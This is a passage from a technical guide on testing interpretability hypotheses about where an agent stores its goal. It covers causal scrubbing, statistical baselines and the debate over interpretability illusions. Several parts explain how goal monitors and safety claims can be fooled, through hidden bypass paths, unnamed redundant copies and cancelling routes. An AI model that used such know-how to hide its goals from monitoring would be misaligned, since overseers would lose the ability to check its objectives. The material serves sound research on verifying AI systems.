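Agents that can recover from mistakes do much better. In a long corridor where each wrong move takes the agent back one square, an agent with 95% agreement advances 0.9 squares per step on average, so it covers 50 squares in about 56 steps. Under the table's assumption, 92% of these walks would fail, but the agent arrives every time, slightly late. The assumption fits Sokoban better, because pushes can be irreversible.

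Some disagreements aren't errors. In an open room, going north and then east may be as good as going east and then north. Errors may also cluster in a few mazes. If all mazes take the same number of steps, an agent that disagrees on half its steps in 2% of mazes and never in the others has an average agreement of 99%, and 98% of its episodes are intact. The mazes with errors may share a feature that the hypothesis leaves out.

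An early mistake could also take the agent somewhere the test set does not cover. Agreement could be lower there, which would lead to more mistakes. Testing on recorded observations cannot detect this, because the observations always come from the path the intact agent took.

The agent's return, meaning the total reward it collects over a whole episode, is therefore worth measuring too. The experimenter would make the replacements at every step, let the agent act on the result, and compare its return with those of the intact agent and an agent that moves at random. Measuring whole episodes also matters for goal swaps, since the OpenVLA edit that looked almost perfect when judged by the first number of an action never made the robot carry out the new task.

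High returns are not enough either, because an agent may reach its target by a different method after the replacements, or the episodes may be too easy for its errors to matter. The scores for single steps help show whether the supposed mechanism causes the success.

### Comparisons instead of a fixed number

The same bypass path can score anywhere from 66.7% to 100%, so no fixed percentage is a good standard for every agent. It is better to compare the score with what the experimenter would expect if the hypothesis were wrong.

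The easiest comparison is with random components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) includes a statistical test of whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour better than random circuits of the same size. For a goal representation, the experimenter would draw random sets of activations from the same layer, each the same size as the candidate. If the candidate beats 29 out of 29 random sets, the experimenter can conclude that it is better than more than 90% of all such sets, because a candidate better than exactly 90% would win all 29 comparisons less than 5% of the time.

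Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence.** On randomly chosen inputs, the circuit should outperform the full network about as often as the network outperforms the circuit.
- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact network's performance.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from a random path that the experimenter adds to the circuit and then removes.

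They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two built by hand behaved as expected. The four found in trained transformers did less well, although all did far better than random circuits. The induction circuit passed two of the three strict tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

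These tests need care when applied to agents. The equivalence test counts how often performance improves or worsens, but doesn't measure by how much. It would reject an explanation that lowered the logit from 3 to 2.99 on every input, but could accept one that caused tiny changes in both directions and a severe failure in one run out of a hundred. The independence test would not detect the two-door agent's bypass path, because the intact agent performs equally well on every input, and a constant score can't be statistically related to anything. The minimality test is more promising. An experimenter who keeps adding activations to the goal representation to remove bypass paths could use it to identify which activations make no difference.

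Beating random components is only a first step, because almost anything involved in the task will do so. The hypothesis should also beat its most plausible rival, which for a shared planner is a set of separate responses for each goal. We can compare the two on single units from two versions of the T-junction agent. One version has a single unit that handles both colours, and the other is the table agent, with a red unit and a blue unit:

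| Hypothesis about the unit | Unit that handles both colours | Red unit of the table agent |
|---|---|---|
| It records the target's side for either colour | 100% | 90.0% |
| It records the target's side for red and does nothing for blue | 50% | 100% |

The red unit's 90.0% is not good evidence for a shared planner, because the rival hypothesis explains the same unit perfectly. The rival has a slight advantage because it permits fewer replacements when the instruction is "red". If the two scores were close, the experimenter would have to allow for this.

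Goal swaps also need a baseline for background noise, which donors with the same goal but a different situation provide. Any effect these donors have must come from the replacement itself or from other information in their activations. In the maze study, 40% of actions changed when the donor's cheese was elsewhere, but 11% changed even when it was in the same place, so the goal may not account for all of the 40%.

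The experimenter should report the score for the worst goal as well as the average. If an agent has five equally common goals, an explanation could average 91.2% by recovering 100% of the loss for four goals and 56% for the fifth. On the two-door agent's scale, an even guess between the doors scores 57%, so the explanation would be no use for the fifth goal. With many goals, the lowest score will be partly due to chance, so the experimenter should measure that goal again on new inputs.

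Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter.

### Matching the standard to the use

How much performance an explanation should preserve depends on how it will be used. A researcher who only wants to describe an agent can accept an incomplete explanation if it outperforms its rivals and they report what it leaves out. "These activations supply about two thirds of the goal's effect on the logit" is a true and useful statement about the two-door agent, even though *g* is not a complete account of its goal.

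An experimenter who wants to change an agent's goal should test the change directly by swapping in each goal of interest, running whole episodes from many starting points, and checking that the agent keeps its other abilities. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not establish how their score relates to success in applications, so even a very good score cannot replace this test. The swap doesn't have to be perfect, though. If a warehouse robot fetches the right box nine times out of ten and can safely try again, that may be enough.

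Researchers should also compare the results with simpler methods, as Greenblatt recommended for interpretability research generally in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* For a robot that follows written instructions, the obvious alternative is to change the instruction. Editing activations is worthwhile only if it does something that a new instruction cannot, such as redirecting an agent that has learned to ignore some of its instructions.

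Vouching for an agent's safety requires far more preserved performance. If a developer claims that an agent has no goal except the one in its goal representation, a bypass path that operates in one situation in a million would make the claim false. Random testing is a weak way to look for such a path. If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 in situations like those tested.

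In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris suggested making the test stricter by searching for the permitted replacements that make a hypothesis look worst, instead of choosing replacements at random. For an agent, this would mean searching for the combination of goal, situation and donors that lowers performance the most. According to the post, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". By that standard, a perfect score on the five-node graph offers little assurance, because the graph doesn't specify how the planner works.

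## How a score can mislead

A false hypothesis about an agent's goal can score 100%, and a true one can score badly. In most such cases the average score looks normal and the fault shows up elsewhere, such as in the results for a single goal or in activations that no ordinary input produces.

### Gains that hide losses

Causal scrubbing compares the average loss before and after the replacements, so it misses changes that cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with two small graphs built by hand. One receives two bits and should compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Instead it returns the first bit, so it is right on two of the four inputs and has an average error of 0.5. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit permits replacing the first bit at random. These replacements make some correct outputs wrong and some wrong outputs correct.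 Over 10,000 resamplings, the average error was 0.51.

That example is weaker than it looks, because shuffled labels also gave an error of 0.50. The graph had no performance above that baseline for a bad hypothesis to reduce, and loss recovered would be zero divided by zero.

The other graph does much better than chance. It adds up a list of digits whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. A random replacement leaves that entry unchanged in half the runs, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of the runs it changes +1 to −1, which lowers the error to 0, and in the other quarter it changes −1 to +1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

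Suppose a half-trained version of the two-door agent follows the instruction "red" with a logit of 3 but guesses when the instruction is "blue". The hypothesis is that its planner turns towards whichever door the instruction names. Causal scrubbing then takes the planner's output from any input with the same correct turn, and half of those inputs have the other instruction.

| Instruction | Loss before scrubbing | Loss after scrubbing |
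|---|---|---|
| red | 0.049 | 0.371 |
| blue | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| Average | 0.371 | 0.371 |

The score is 100%, even though this agent has no working plan for "blue". Reporting results separately for each goal reveals the problem. Path patching also reveals it, because it averages the size of the change in each run, which gives 0.322 instead of 0. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual losses for this reason. They add that cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because its loss can fall further. Scores for goals that an agent has only half learned therefore need the most care.

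A score above 100% can point to a related fault. Redwood Research notes that two parts of a network may make the same random error at the same time, and that drawing them from separate donors partly cancels the errors. Suppose two activations each add 1 to the logit for the correct door on half of the inputs and subtract 1 on the other half, always together. The logit is then 5 or 1, and the average loss is 0.160. With separate donors, the logit is 5, 3, 3 or 1, and the average loss drops to 0.104. The score is 103.7%, and the excess could offset the loss from a real omission elsewhere in the hypothesis. Giving both activations the same donor removes the excess.

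Redwood Research also describes networks that combine a rule of thumb with components that suppress it where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them can overstate how much the rule contributes. For example, an agent might have a habit of heading straight for its target and a separate component that suppresses the habit when a wall is in the way. An explanation that mentioned only the habit would score too well in tests on open rooms. Adding mazes in which the habit leads to a dead end would show that the explanation is incomplete.

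### Hypotheses that permit too little

A hypothesis that every part of the network matters permits no replacements, so it always passes. No one would propose it seriously, but it is easy to accidentally write a hypothesis that permits very few replacements.

The claim that the planner outputs the correct turn can recover 100% of the loss even when the network performs badly. This happens for any network that beats shuffled labels if the test replaces only that output and all inputs are equally likely. The test swaps outputs only between inputs with the same correct answer. Each output is still scored against that answer, so the swaps move losses from one input to another without changing their average. The half-trained agent passed for this reason. Replacing the planner's output is informative only if the experimenter examines inputs individually or also replaces something further upstream.

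A score can also mislead when a variable has too many values. In a design with 5 goals and 40 mazes, each goal has 40 possible donors and each maze has 5. If the experimenter also includes the number of steps the agent has taken in the situation variable, many inputs may have no donor but themselves, and the situation node would pass without being tested.

It helps to publish, next to the score, how many donors each node had and how often a donor differed from the reference input in its goal or situation. The experimenter can also apply the same hypothesis to an agent known to lack the structure in question, such as the agent with separate tables for "red" and "blue". If that agent also passes, the score is not evidence for a shared planner.

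### Copies that the hypothesis leaves out

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a network that decides by a majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that names only a bare majority of them explains the behaviour perfectly, since the rest cannot change the result. Their score measures whether the named paths are sufficient, so a perfect score does not mean the list is complete.

Suppose an agent keeps five copies of the instruction "red" and follows the majority. An experimenter names three of them. Feeding "blue" to the other two will change nothing, and overwriting the three named copies with "blue" will send the agent to the blue door. Any of the ten possible sets of three would give the same results. But a developer who monitored only the three named copies could be misled. If one of these and both unnamed copies switched to "blue", the agent would go to the blue door while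 two of the three monitored copies still held "red".

Real networks add up many overlapping signals more often than they count votes. If the network is confident, a loss-based score can be close to 100% even when several copies are missing, as it was for the two-door agent with both routes doubled in strength.

The experimenter can look for missing copies by overwriting some named components together with some unnamed ones. In the agent with five copies, overwriting two named copies changes nothing. Overwriting those two and any unnamed copy reverses the turn, which shows that the unnamed copy matters as much as the named ones.

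### Directions that create a route

An experimenter who searches for the goal along arbitrary directions, instead of in single neurons, has many more chances to find something that passes the test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap along such a direction can produce the expected effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

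Their simplest case is a network with three hidden activations. It copies its input *x* into the first and third, and leaves the second at 0. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but never varies, so the third alone determines the output.

Let *x* be the goal, with +1 for "red" and −1 for "blue". The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for "red" and (−1, 0, −1) for "blue". Suppose the experimenter takes a "red" run and replaces only its component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two activations, with the same component from a "blue" run. The activations become (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The swap works perfectly, even though the third activation still has its "red" value. The difference between the two goals came from the first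 activation, and the chosen direction carried it into the second, which became −1 although it is 0 on every ordinary input.

Causal scrubbing would not catch this either. If the experimenter keeps the part along (1, 1, 0) from the "red" run and takes everything else from the "blue" run, the activations are (0, 1, −1) and the output is +1, as the false hypothesis predicts. Two incompatible accounts of where the goal lies therefore both score 100%. The experimenter can tell them apart by replacing the first two activations entirely, which gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at +1.

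Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name. The signal can travel along the running total and bypass layer 8's block of neurons. Earlier research had found that this block contributes little. They still used distributed alignment search to look for the signal both in the block and in the running total, and measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name.

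| Activations replaced | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the block of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the main name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
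| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The three replacements give roughly the same result for the running total, but for the block of neurons, most of the effect disappears when the experimenter either removes the disconnected part or replaces the whole block. A disconnected part is easy to find because at least three quarters of the block's dimensions cannot affect its output. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the result could not depend on anything the block had learned.

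### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as real features of how a network's activations are arranged.

They begin with the three-activation network. Makelov and colleagues accept its third activation as the true carrier of the signal, but it fails their own test. Part of its direction cannot affect the output, yet removing that part reduces the effect of a swap to 20% of what it was. With an input of 1 and a donor of 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

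The 20% comes from using the remaining direction at its reduced length. The suspect direction keeps 40% when treated the same way, more than the accepted one. If we rescale both remainders to full length, each produces the whole effect, because this network has only one output and every remainder points the same way. The test therefore cannot identify the right explanation here, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

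Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. A preference can shrink by about half without changing any prediction, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Since the model does the task correctly over 90% of the time, they consider the 4.2% of changed predictions a failure to find anything. Their rerun gave similar figures, with about 70% of predictions as expected for the running total and 4% for the block of neurons. Makelov and colleagues had defended the more sensitive measure, saying that several components often contribute to one signal and that three like this one would reliably change the prediction.

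Another experiment made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The reply's objection seems decisive here, because the search learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore be only a way to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. That would not remove the problem in GPT-2 small, where the test sentences already used new names, objects and templates.

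The two groups partly disagree about what an explanation should describe. One could say the suspect direction and another direction both carry the signal but normally cancel out, and that the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because by the same argument nearly every block that a signal passes would contain a hidden pair of cancelling signals. They also concede that their view depends on treating such blocks as natural units, because a rotation of the three hidden activations would exchange the roles of the two directions.

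A direction that activates a route the agent does not normally use could still be useful for retargeting if it reliably changes what the agent pursues. It would be useless for monitoring, because reading it would not show which activations control the agent in an ordinary run. To find where the agent keeps its goal, an experimenter should replace the whole component as well as the direction, and should look in a bottleneck such as the running total, which later updates cannot bypass at that position.

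More flexible mappings make false passes even easier, as Sutter and colleagues showed for arbitrary reversible functions. Even with linear directions, several explanations may pass, so a score close to 100% is no reason to prefer the one tested first. Choosing between them requires an experiment for which they imply different results, such as replacing the first two activations in the example above.

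### Goals that do not fit the situation

A true hypothesis can also score poorly. One cause is a replacement that creates a combination that never came up in the network's training, such as the goal of opening a chest in a room without one.

Suppose an agent has five goals and 40 mazes. One goal is to open a chest, but only 10 of the mazes contain one. The other four goals are possible in every maze, so there are 170 possible pairs of goal and maze. If the experimenter swaps goals between random pairs with different goals, 5.4% of the swaps will give the agent the goal of opening a chest that does not exist. Even if every other swap works, accuracy could be as low as 94.6%.

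To check for this, the experimenter can report possible and impossible combinations separately. If all the failures are among the impossible combinations, they do not count against the hypothesis as a claim about ordinary runs. If failures are just as common among the possible ones, the hypothesis is probably wrong. The experimenter should use the rules of the environment to decide which combinations are impossible before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss every failed swap as impossible.

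Some odd combinations are harder to see because they arise inside the network. To find them, the experimenter can compare each layer's activations after a replacement with those from ordinary runs. In the three-activation network, a value of −1 would stand out in an activation that is otherwise always 0. An unusual activation makes a failure harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the hypothesis is true. The experimenter can then repeat the test with donors more similar to the reference input.

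### Later components that compensate

A network may also compensate for the experimenter's change. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive parts of language models took over when the researchers disabled an earlier component. Replacing only that component would make it look unimportant.

Suppose a T-junction agent computes 3 × *g* × *s* as usual but also has a checker that rereads the instruction and compares it with *g*. The checker outputs 0 when they agree, as they do in every ordinary run, and adds 4 to the score for the instructed door when they disagree. If the experimenter changes *g* from "red" to "blue", the planner favours the blue door by 3 and the checker favours the red door by 4, so the agent still goes to the red door 73% of the time.

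The failed swap suggests that *g* is not the goal representation, even though *g* alone determines the turn in every ordinary run. Causal scrubbing would avoid this mistake if the hypothesis omitted the checker. It would use the checker's output from an ordinary run on another input, where that output is 0, and the agent would recover 100% of the loss.

The experimenter can detect compensation by repeating the swap while holding later components outside the planner at their values from the reference run. With the checker held at 0, the agent goes to the blue door 95% of the time. If holding the later components makes no difference, compensation is not the explanation, and the hypothesis is probably about the wrong activations.

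The original failure still matters, however, to a developer who wants to retarget the agent. The checker would undo the new goal in deployment as it did in the test, so the developer would also have to change or disable the checker.

### Quantities with no exact match

Distances, speeds and angles rarely match exactly between inputs. Rounding them supplies more donors, but it can make a true hypothesis fail.

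Suppose an agent compares a left-hand route of 5.0 metres with a right-hand route of 5.4 metres and takes the shorter. The experimenter replaces the left-hand distance with a donor's value, which may differ from it by up to 0.5 metres in either direction. If all values in that range are equally likely, the replacement is longer than 5.4 metres in 10% of runs, and the agent wrongly takes the right-hand route. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres instead of 0.5, the agent never makes this mistake.

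An experimenter can tell these errors from a wrong hypothesis by repeating the test with several tolerances. Errors due to rounding should shrink towards zero as the match gets closer. If the activation does not represent distance, many errors should remain even with very close matches. The experimenter has to exclude the reference input from being its own donor, and should require a different goal or maze, because otherwise a tight tolerance would make any hypothesis pass.

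In a simulated maze, the experimenter can avoid rounding by placing a key and a gem so that each is exactly 5.0 metres away. If the distances don't match exactly, the experimenter can use a version of causal scrubbing that Redwood Research tried, in which a hypothesis can give close matches more weight than distant ones.

### Passing on old inputs and failing on new ones

Even a genuine pass applies only to inputs like those in the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat a set of paths as unimportant if their effects on the test data are close to zero or cancel out, and either condition may fail on other inputs.

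Suppose an agent sees a sign with either the word "red" in red paint or the word "blue" in blue paint. Its goal representation *g* copies the word. Two other activations also feed directly into the planner. One encodes the paint colour and adds 2 to the score for the door of that colour, and the other encodes the word and subtracts 2 from the score for the door it names. They cancel exactly on every test input. Causal scrubbing takes both activations from the same donor input, so they still cancel, and the hypothesis that only *g* and *s* matter recovers 100% of the loss.

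A new sign has the word "red" painted in blue. The planner still favours the red door by 3, but both other activations now favour the blue door, by a total of 4. The blue door therefore leads by 1, and the agent goes there 73% of the time. Overwriting *g* would not have revealed this problem beforehand, because it worked on all the old signs.

A larger test set helps only if it includes the combination of word and paint that the current data lack. The experimenter can get some warning from the old signs by taking the two activations from separate donors, which creates that combination and lowers the loss recovered to 79.7%. Using separate donors can also cause the false failures described above, so the next step should be to build a sign with the missing combination and watch what the agent does.

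Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using this limitation to monitor a network after training. If an explanation held throughout training but stops accounting for the same behaviour in use, the network may have started producing that behaviour in another way. A monitor could flag the change even if the agent still went to the right door.

### Letting an adversary refine the hypothesis

Redwood Research regards interpretability arguments as provisional because new details can overturn an argument that looked sound. It therefore proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in any way, with the aim of changing the scrubbed performance as much as possible. If a small addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

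The adversary offers a second hypothesis, and the experimenter makes only the replacements that both hypotheses allow. For the painted sign, the adversary could add that the word activation matters. Scrubbing then keeps that activation consistent with *g* but still takes the paint from a random donor. In half the runs, the paint has the other colour and the logit for the correct door drops from 3 to −1. The loss recovered therefore falls from 100% to 57.8%, which exposes the hidden routes without requiring any new signs.

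This procedure cannot catch every kind of cancellation. In the graph whose totals are 2 too high, the adversary can add the claim that the last entry matters, and the average error stays at 2.0. Searching for the worst permitted replacements would catch this case. If the donor's last entry is always +1, the average error rises to 3.0 and the false hypothesis fails. However, a co-author of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* noted that the worst case is less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. A single bad donor could ruin the score of an explanation that is right nearly everywhere.

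An adversary can also produce false failures, for example by choosing donors that put the agent in impossible situations. The experimenter has to limit the adversary to combinations that could really occur, and check the failures it finds in the same way as any others.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gains cancel losses | The average is steady but results for single goals or inputs change | Report each goal separately and average the size of each change |
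| Shared errors drawn from separate donors | The score exceeds 100% | Give the affected activations one donor |
| Hypothesis permits too little | Few donors, or an agent without the claimed structure also passes | Count the donors and test such an agent |
| Missing copies of the goal | Several different sets of activations pass | Overwrite part of the named set together with components outside it |
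| Direction opens an unused route | Swapping the direction works but swapping its whole component does not | Replace the whole component and compare activations with ordinary runs |
| Mapping is too flexible | An untrained network passes, or rival explanations do | Restrict the mapping, use new test inputs and find a test on which the rivals differ |
| Goal does not fit the situation | Failures occur mainly in combinations that cannot arise | Separate possible from impossible pairs before the test |
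| Later components compensate | A swap has little effect until later components are held fixed | Repeat the swap with those components at their reference values |
| Donors match only approximately | Errors shrink as the match gets closer | Vary the tolerance or build exact matches |
| Test inputs are too narrow | The score drops when omitted activations come from separate donors | Build the missing inputs and let an adversary refine the hypothesis |
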